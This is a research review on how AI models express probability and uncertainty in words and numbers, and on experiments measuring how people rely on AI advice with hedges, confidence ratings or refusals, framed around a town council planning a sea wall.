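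The council would face the same calculation with a signpost. Suppose the chance of severe sea-level rise is 10 percent, and an early warning appears on the tide gauge in 80 percent of severe cases and 10 percent of others. Out of 100 possible futures, 10 are severe, and the warning appears in 8 of those and in 9 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 17 warnings, or 47 percent, are therefore real, but a councillor might think a warning means an 80 percent chance of severe rise. If an advisor explains the signpost with these counts, the council doesn't have to combine the percentages itself.

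Officials also can't use information that never reaches them. The Institute of Medicine found that the EPA often put its uncertainty analyses in appendices and left the ranges out of its summaries. Planners who rely on a single projection, as most did in the climate risk assessments described earlier, may still be able to use a range. They may rely on one projection because of the report they received or because a building code requires a single height.

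In all these studies the forecasts came from scientists, their models or intelligence analysts. The New Zealand officials said that trust and working relationships made it easier to discuss uncertainty, and they could ask a scientist they knew why a model left something out. A council may have no such relationship with an AI advisor. None of the researchers tested whether officials would give the same 15 percent estimate more or less weight if it came from an AI.

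## Tests of how AI models express uncertainty

If the council gets its 15 percent from an AI advisor, the outcome depends on how the model uses words and numbers as well as on how the council reads them. Researchers have mostly tested models on questions with known answers, because only those are easy to mark. A few have used questions that nobody can answer yet, which are closer to the council's.

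### What models take probability words to mean

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, eleven OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and five smaller models (two sizes of Gemma 4, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B). Each model rated each expression ten times. The researchers then compared the averages with a summary of 20 older studies of people.

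The models ranked the probability words in the same order as people do, and their estimates matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people. Some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance, while others take it to mean about 50 percent.

For most other words, the models' numbers were slightly higher than people's. The gap averaged about 5 points for "unlikely" and "likely", and between 1 and 2 points for "very unlikely" and "very likely". These gaps are small compared with the differences among human readers, a quarter of whom took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent.

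Some older models differed more from people. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal's *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some English expressions but not others, and diverged further in Chinese contexts. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026), their university's account of the study, reports that the models' readings differed from people's by more than chance would explain for 13 of 17 phrases. GPT-4 often put "likely" near 80 percent, while people put it at about two thirds. GPT-4 was not always closer to people than the older GPT-3.5.

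How a model interprets a word like "unlikely" can also depend on the statement the word qualifies. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Belem and colleagues in which models assigned the same expression a higher probability when it qualified a statement they treated as true. People did this much less. An AI advisor that summarises a glaciologist's "unlikely" might therefore change the meaning to fit what it learned about the ice in training.

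Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked the model separately what number that word meant. On average, the second number differed from the first by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were all off by more than 26 points, a larger error than they would have made by answering "50" every time.

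An error of 4.5 points is harmless for many purposes, but it could raise the council's probability from 8.5 percent to above the break-even point of 10 percent. A model can make this error whenever it replaces a number with a word in its notes and later converts the word back into a number, so it should keep the original number.

Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them steadier but also produced some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90 percent chance. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a 1 percent chance, because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

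### How often a model's "very likely" is right

A model can define "very likely" correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if only half of the answers it calls "very likely" are right.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o and six other models answer questions using phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". For each phrase, they then looked for the probability that best predicted which answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, this was 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.677 for "almost certain", compared with 0.853 and 0.920 in studies of people.

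These numbers don't measure what GPT-4o takes the phrases to mean, so they don't contradict the results of Petridis and colleagues. They are also doubtful measures of accuracy. "Likely" has a value of exactly 0, which would mean GPT-4o was never right when it used the word. The highest value in the published comparison is exactly 1, and three unrelated phrases share the value 0.355. The method may have stretched the values to fill the scale, or had too few examples of some phrases.

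Duan and colleagues also took pairs of GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and used the human values to score how confident each answer's wording was. The right answer scored higher only 41 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. With values fitted to GPT-4o, it scored higher about 60 percent of the time. On these problems, a reader who took GPT-4o's phrases at face value would have trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones.

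### A word for the chance and a word for its support

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models can express a probability and its second-order uncertainty separately.

Each model was given 100 estimates of the chance of some event, such as a catastrophic flood next year, presented as the output of a forecasting system. It had to choose one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms for the event and one of seven phrases for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

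The researchers drew the estimates from bell-like distributions whose most probable value ranged from 5 to 95 percent. They also set a number, from 50 to 950, that worked like the number of past observations behind the forecast, so a higher number put the estimates closer together. They combined ten most probable values with ten values of this number to make 100 predictions, and placed these in six contexts, including floods, cancer, restaurants and the northern lights.

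To score the words, they compared every pair of predictions for which a model had chosen different words. A pair counted as 1 if the stronger word went with the higher value, 0 if it went with the lower one, and 0.5 if the values were equal. They then reduced the score of any model that left some of the words unused:

score = average over all pairs × log(number of words used) / log(7)

| Model | Likelihood words | Uncertainty words |
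|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 had an impressive likelihood score, using the same word every time it saw the same prediction and moving consistently up the scale as the chance rose. The score measures only the order of the words, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared each word with the middle of its published range. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while most other models were off by 24 to 41.

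The formula accounts for part of the apparent collapse in the uncertainty scores. A model that sorted the predictions perfectly would score only 0.36 if it used two words and 0.56 if it used three. A model that picked among all seven words at random would score about 0.50, higher than any of the nine models did. The low scores therefore show that the models used few of the words, but are weaker evidence of how well they used them.

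### Why the models chose the middle words

All nine models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably put uncertainty into words. They also acknowledge that some of the caution may have been appropriate, and their test gives good reason to think so.

None of the predictions was very uncertain, since even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. If the most probable value was 45 percent, nearly all the estimates fell between about 31 and 59 percent. A careful person might well call that "somewhat uncertain", but "completely uncertain" would be wrong. The scoring penalised models for leaving out words that fitted none of the predictions.

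The models' answers may also reflect confusing instructions. One prompt was for the "uncertainty in the predicted risk", which is second-order uncertainty, but the published paraphrases were about how uncertain the event was. A flood with a 50 percent chance is as uncertain as an event can be, even if every estimate of its probability is 50 percent.

The main scoring also ranked predictions by the number of observations behind them, which doesn't always match how widely the estimates spread. Estimates near 5 percent bunch together more than estimates near 45 percent. With a setting of 50 observations, estimates around 5 percent have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, while estimates around 45 percent have one of about 4 points even with 150 observations. A model that called the first group more certain because of its narrower spread would lose marks.

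Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore rescored the answers by variance, which measures the spread directly. Scores rose from 0.37 to 0.57 for GPT-5.4, from 0.33 to 0.54 for Qwen3 32B, from 0.23 to 0.46 for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 0.28 to 0.42 for Olmo 3 7B. This suggests that the models had detected the spread, but a model that took "uncertain" to mean "close to fifty-fifty" would also gain from the rescoring, because variance is highest for chances near 50 percent.

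Telling the models the two settings outright did not help them. The researchers infer that the difficulty is in choosing the words, not in reading the numbers. That is plausible, because "somewhat certain" has no published range like the one the IPCC gives for "very likely". People given the same seven phrases might do no better, but the experiment had no human group.

Even a perfect score would not have helped the council much. If half of the estimates were 2 percent and half were 15, their standard deviation would be 6.5 points, slightly less than that of the most scattered set in the test. A model could fairly describe this as "somewhat uncertain", yet the council would need a different wall for each figure. No single phrase can convey that the estimates fall on both sides of 10 percent, or that they differ because of a dispute about ice cliffs.

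The test has other limits. Six of the nine models were small, and OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.4. Real advisors also write whole paragraphs, where they can explain themselves or leave things out. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain a medical probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A council facing a flood may also be in a severe situation or sound anxious.

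### What a model's stated confidence tracks

Many people would ask an AI advisor how sure it is. Its stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested models in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later the model saw its answer again and chose whether to show that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o ran without extended reasoning; Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think and gpt-oss-120B ran with it; and Qwen 3 235B ran both ways.

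Kumaran then measured how well the confidence ratings predicted whether an answer was right, and how well they predicted whether the model would later show or withhold it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratings predicted the model's decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 on average.

Some gap of this kind is unsurprising, because if a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict its decisions well even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore also used the probability that the model had assigned internally to its chosen answer. In the models without extended reasoning, this probability identified right answers better than stated confidence did. Kumaran then removed from the stated confidence everything that the internal probability could account for. On the main rating scale, what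 remained still predicted the later decision (0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49).

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before the option of withholding an answer came up. From this activity, a simple statistical method could predict whether Gemma would later withhold its answer with a score of 0.94, but it could predict whether the answer was right with a score of only about 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activity along a direction linked to stated confidence, Gemma's later decisions shifted too.

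Stated confidence therefore reflects something inside the model, but it is closer to readiness to stand by an answer than to the strength of the evidence. It still contains some information about the truth, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But a council that hears "I am 80 percent confident" shouldn't read the figure as a measured success rate, and certainly not as the chance of severe rise, which is a different quantity.

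### Whether confidence guides the choice to answer

A sensible advisor needs to be surer of its facts when a mistake would be expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test of this called RiskEval. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, answering is worthwhile only when:

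*c* > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if it is more than 91 percent sure, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is more than 99 percent sure.

The researchers stated the penalty in the prompt and varied it from almost nothing to 100. The ten models hardly changed how often they declined. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference. Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if it had applied the formula to its stated confidence. The table gives results for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The researchers rescaled the scores to allow for the size of the penalty.

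| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score if it had followed the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
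| DeepSeek V3.2 Think | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3 Next Think | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

On these questions, the models' stated confidence was 47 to 85 points away from their actual accuracy on average. They therefore estimated their uncertainty poorly here, although Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate it well but fail to act on it. A model that never answered would score 0, and all ten models scored below that even with the formula. The formula did improve their scores, but this does not prove that the confidence ratings were informative, because the penalty for wrong answers was so large that any rule that made the models decline more often would have raised their scores.

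Another experiment found more sensitivity to risk. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 thousands of simple choices, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, or whether it was missing a "the". When the prompt said that one of the two answers was risky, all three models gave that answer less readily. Their confidence ratings also helped separate right answers from wrong ones, though none of the models used all the information available to it.

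The two results are compatible because the models in Servajean and Servajean's study could respond to risk by choosing the other answer, while those in RiskEval could respond only by declining to answer. Models may be particularly unlikely to decline. That would matter when an advisor lacks a fact, such as the height of the present wall, because it might guess instead of asking. It matters less for the final decision about the wall, which the council makes.

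### How often models' ranges contain the truth

*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes FermiEval, a test that uses rough estimation problems to check whether a model's ranges contain the true value as often as its stated confidence implies.

Several models gave ranges that contained the truth less often than their stated confidence implied. When the researchers asked for ranges with higher confidence, the share containing the truth often stopped rising well below the target. They suggest that a model may draw its ranges from only the middle of the possible answers. If a model covered only the middle 60 percent of what the evidence allows, for example, even a range given with complete certainty would miss the truth four times in ten. A council could not fix this by asking for a 99 percent range instead of a 95 percent one.

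The researchers were able to correct the ranges with conformal prediction, which checks a model's ranges against questions with known answers and adjusts its ranges for new questions accordingly. This works when the new questions resemble the old ones. A town could use past winters to test an advisor's ranges for next winter's highest surge, but it has no collection of past ice-sheet collapses to use in adjusting a range for 2100.

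### Questions without a knowable answer

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested models on questions meant to be impossible to settle now, including long-range forecasts, puzzles about invented things, ethical dilemmas, and dealings with opponents whose intentions are unknown. Bogdan theorizes that long reasoning makes answers worse when the reasoner can't tell how reliable its evidence is.

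In a first screening, Bogdan gave 36 questions with fixed answer choices to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. All four answered "cannot be determined" to 6 of them. Individual models may have given that answer much more often. If each had given it 64 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would have given it on about 6 questions. On 5 other questions, the models all gave the same definite answer, and Bogdan replaced those questions.

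The main run used 31 such questions and 14 ordinary ones about arithmetic and probability. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Phi-3.5, Mistral 7B, and Qwen2.5 in 7B, 14B and 32B sizes. Each of the 31 questions included "cannot be determined" as an answer option, and a model was correct only if it chose that option. Bogdan had also planned to have three experts rate the quality of answers to 46 other questions, but left those questions for a later study.

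The seven models chose "cannot be determined" 77.1 percent of the time when they answered directly, and 62 to 67 percent when told to reason first. The drop was large in the Qwen models, but in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was too small to be sure of. Phi-3.5 did better with reasoning. On the ordinary questions, reasoning made almost no difference. None of the models was trained specifically to reason at length, so the result may not apply to the models people now use for difficult questions.

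This is good evidence that telling some models to reason can make them more willing to commit to an answer. Whether that is a mistake depends on the scoring, which is unsound for many of the questions.

One sample forecasting question is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30 percent of all African trade by 2030. Nobody knows yet, but people will find out, and a good forecaster can give a probability now. Another is whether physicists will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. An answer of "no" may be overconfident, or it may be sensible because "no" is much more likely than "yes". The scoring counts it as an error either way, and Bogdan did not check any answer against what later happened.

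At least one of the invented puzzles seems to have an answer. It defines a "fnobel" as a sequence in which each term is at most (1 + 1/*k*) times the previous term, where *k* is the previous term's position. The question is whether the sequence 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on is a fnobel "of order 1". The second term is 1.5, below its limit of 2, and the third is about 1.67, below its limit of 2.25. Every later term is also within its limit, so the answer appears to be "yes", although the puzzle doesn't explain what "order" means. In a pilot with Mistral 7B, longer reasoning led the model to answer "cannot be determined" more often, which Bogdan counted as a success.

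Other questions are about what someone should do. In one, a firm must decide whether to join a safety standard without knowing what its rivals or an unpredictable regulator will do. "Cannot be determined" may be a fair description of the consequences, but the firm still has to join or stay out. It could list what might happen and then choose using maxmin, minimax regret or plain averaging. Bogdan had replaced an earlier version because the models mostly agreed to hold back, which he attributed to a maxmin "reflex". A council asking about its wall would want advice based on a decision rule, with the rule stated openly.

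The way Bogdan selected the questions also affects the 77.1 percent figure. He removed questions on which models agreed on a definite answer and kept those on which they agreed that there was none. Two of the screening models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, then took the main test. The figure might also be lower in ordinary use, because people who ask for advice rarely offer "cannot be determined" as an option.

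Bogdan's format did not allow answers such as "between 2 and 15 percent, and nobody can yet say which", so a model that gave the council's best available answer would have scored zero. A fairer test would collect probabilities for the forecasts and score them once the results were known. For questions that will stay open, experts could judge whether a model had explained what is unknown, who might find out, and what to do in the meantime.

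## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Even a perfect explanation from a model of what is unknown would help the council only if councillors used it. To study how people respond to such information, researchers have begun giving them questions and an AI's answers, sometimes with a warning attached, and recording what they do.

### Why people with an AI stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

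In the first experiment, people without the AI withheld 36 percent of their answers, and people who could consult it withheld 6 percent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for withholding an answer.

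| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
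| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the experiment with confidence ratings, unpaid people without the AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average. Those with the AI rated theirs at 76, although they gave about a third as many right answers.

Among people who had the AI, payment made them consult it slightly less often and answer more accurately, but they still left far fewer questions blank than people without it. Under the payment terms, answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50 percent sure. In the experiment with payment reminders, people without the AI would have lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions and people with it about 36 cents, while anyone who left every question blank would have lost nothing.

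Participants didn't know the advice was wrong, and someone who has found AI reliable on other trivia has some reason to trust it. This weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that people can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was wrong. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The drop in correct answers is more worrying than the drop in withheld ones, because it means some people gave up answers they would have got right.

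In these experiments, the AI never admitted that it didn't know, and every question had an answer that someone could find by watching the film. A councillor who would have said "nobody knows how fast the ice will melt" might likewise stop saying so after an AI gives a figure in fluent prose, but nobody has tested this with a question that has no known answer.

### Relying less and choosing better

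When nearly all the advice is wrong, anything that makes people follow less of it will raise their accuracy. Most advisors give a mixture of right and wrong advice, so a researcher needs two measures. Reliance is how often people follow the advice. Discrimination is how well they separate the right advice from the wrong:

discrimination = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

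Suppose an advisor gives a council 100 pieces of advice, of which 70 are right, and the council accepts 80 percent of both the right and the wrong advice. A warning that lowers both rates to 60 percent prevents 6 mistakes but also leads the council to reject 14 more pieces of good advice. The council relies on the advisor less, but discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is still zero. A warning that halves the acceptance of wrong advice and doesn't change the acceptance of right advice prevents 12 mistakes and raises discrimination to 40 percentage points.

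Neither measure is the same as trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. The earlier experiments on ranges and admissions of uncertainty mostly measured trust, so they can't show whether a warning improves either kind of behaviour.

### What models know and what readers think they know

A model's internal probabilities may contain useful information about its accuracy that its answers don't convey to the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with 301 Americans. Each person saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned internally to its answer. They chose questions across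 a wide range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the answers were more accurate than they really were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

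Other participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each explanation was long, short, or a bare statement of about nine words that gave no reasons. Readers' confidence closely tracked the certainty of the opening phrase. It also rose with length, although long explanations made readers no better at spotting errors than the bare statements did. An advisor that adds paragraphs about ice physics to a doubtful figure may therefore make the figure seem more certain.

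The researchers showed these phrases without matching them to the model's confidence. Afterwards they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, to simulate an advisor that says "I am not sure" when its internal probability is low. In this simulation, readers gave better calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The real effect could be larger, because participants had no chance to learn that the phrases were reliable.

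Despite this better discrimination, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the phrases matched the model's confidence. Participants agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer to the same questions was right 39 percent of the time. The phrases could help people recognize when to doubt the model, but most of them knew too little about the subject to find a better answer.

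The council knows no more about ice than these participants knew about the subjects they were tested on. But it can respond to doubt in ways that a multiple-choice test doesn't allow, such as paying for a survey or building a wall that it can raise later. Steyvers and colleagues may therefore understate how useful an accurate warning would be to a council.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

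In an early experiment on how to word a hedge, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine with no hedges, with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", or with impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so some right answers had a hedge and some wrong answers didn't.

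People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, they seemed to do better because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

Hedges placed at random may have helped by prompting participants to check the answers, which they could do by opening the linked sources. Checking lets people tell right answers from wrong ones even when the hedges don't. If this is the reason, the same hedge would help less with the council's question about 2100, because no source contains the answer.

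The experiment found a reliable effect for only one of the two wordings, which doesn't prove that they work differently or that an advisor should always hedge in the first person. The wordings also mean different things. "I'm not sure" suited medical questions that other people could answer, but "it's not clear" is more accurate about the collapse of ice cliffs.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a phrase that comes closer to an admission of irreducible uncertainty, along with dozens of others.

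| Words before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People treated "it's impossible to say for sure" like any other strong hedge. The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, too few to detect a small difference. The AI also went on to give an answer, which slightly contradicted the phrase. Because the experiment measured reliance, it can't show whether people understood that the AI was describing what is known in general, not just what it knew.

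### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A long answer can be sound in one sentence and doubtful in the next, so a single hedge at the top may be too crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways to show where the doubt lies. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. Another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The fourth saw shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. (Researchers call this the token level, after the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time.)

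| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 64.8% |

None of the displays reliably changed discrimination or accuracy, but they did change other behaviour, not always for the better. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. People who saw the diagram clicked on a source for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people who were shown no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. The diagram and the single score both made people less confident in their own answers.

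Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere, but their accuracy did not improve, so there is no sign that they judged it well. A thorough account of uncertainty could likewise make a council feel that it had already checked the figure and lead it not to call the county engineer.

The three displays differed in how they measured uncertainty as well as in their level of detail. The scores for answers and arguments came from asking the model how uncertain it was, while the shading came from its word probabilities. A word can have a low probability only because another word would have worked just as well. The researchers also deliberately kept scores that were overconfident, as models' scores often are. A display can help people find errors only if the scores or probabilities behind it help identify them.

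### Hedges in the right place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separates the wording of a hedge from the quality of the signal behind it. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a coloured piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, had to pick it out of 24 and place it on a board that the person couldn't see. The AI picked the right piece only about 36 percent of the time. The recordings were shown to 210 people in the UK, who judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move.

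Some people saw the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. Others also saw a precise description of the chosen piece. Two further groups saw the description plus hedges on certain moves. For one, the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added hedges wherever the model's stated probabilities were widely spread. A last group saw the original messages and the board.

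| What people saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message and description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with hedges on known errors | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
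| Original message and board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

The two sets of hedges made the AI sound about equally unsure but had very different effects on decisions. People who saw the well-placed hedges accepted fewer wrong moves, and only slightly fewer right ones. They told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty reduced acceptance of right moves more than of wrong ones. Of the 42 moves with these hedges, 29 (69 percent) were wrong, compared with 64 percent of all moves, so the hedges were placed little better than at random. People accepted right moves with these hedges 49 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the same moves with only a description. People who saw these hedges were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw only the description, although that difference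 could be due to chance. They were clearly worse at it than people who saw the well-placed hedges.

A test that measured only how unsure the AI sounded would have scored the two designs equally. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy rose with first-person hedges, although Poelitz and colleagues cite that experiment as another case where hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

More than half of the improvement came from the description, which contained no statement of doubt. It let people compare what the AI had done with what they wanted. An advisor could do the same for the council by naming the ice model behind a figure and the processes that the model leaves out. The people in the puzzle study already knew which piece was right, so this would help the council's engineer more than a councillor who has never heard of the model.

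An advisor giving projections for 2100 would have to place its hedges according to what people know about the evidence, such as where it is thin or where experts disagree, because nobody knows which projections are wrong. The model's own confidence is a weak guide to where hedges belong, as it was in the tests of models even on questions with known answers.

### When the AI declines to answer

A stronger warning is to give no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with an AI's answers, some true and some invented. For some groups, the AI also replied "I am unable to answer that question" two or four times. Half of these groups were also given a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

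People were most satisfied with true answers, then invented ones, then refusals, even though they rated the invented answers less accurate than the true ones. When there were two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance. It made no difference whether the reason given was a lack of information or conflicting information.

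Refusals didn't lower people's overall opinion of the system, except among those who most disliked uncertainty. They also didn't make its other answers seem more accurate or help people tell the true answers from the invented ones. Nahar and colleagues point out that if people prefer a doubtful answer to a refusal, training models on users' ratings will reward guessing. But satisfaction, like trust, doesn't measure whether people make better decisions.

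Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They gave 455 people eight choices about personal finance. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. Some were told that the AI would advise only when its input was judged to be useful, and it showed them "No advice available" on two of the first six choices. The researchers recorded how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two choices.

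Among the 30 percent who rated their own financial skills highest, people whose AI had sometimes stayed silent took its advice 53 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for people whose AI always gave advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 percent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Staying silent at times may therefore do more to make a confident engineer take an AI's advice than a new councillor who is less sure of their skills.

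The silence may not account for all of the benefit, however. Where one group saw "No advice available", the other saw a recommendation to take a particular good option, even if they had already chosen another that was just as good. Such suggestions may have annoyed people who thought they knew the subject. Like the film questions, this experiment can't measure discrimination, because all the advice was sound. The silences were also random, so they didn't depend on what the AI, or anyone else, could know.

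### Nobody has tested "nobody can know"

No published experiment appears to have had an AI advisor tell people that nobody can know the answer and then recorded what they decided. The refusals that mentioned conflicting information come close, but those questions had known answers, and the researchers measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy rather than decisions. Howe and colleagues used a storm passage that did describe something unpredictable, but the passage came from scientists, and the team measured trust.

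*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether professionals want an AI to separate the kinds of uncertainty. It surveyed clinicians about two cases that an AI prescribing system might pass to a doctor. One involved aleatory uncertainty and the other a gap in knowledge, though the survey didn't label them that way. About 60 percent of the clinicians said the cases needed fundamentally different approaches.

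| What clinicians wanted from the AI | Aleatory uncertainty | Gap in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

When the uncertainty came from chance, most clinicians still wanted help with the choice. A council may well want the same. But the survey covered only what clinicians would like to see, not what they would do with it.

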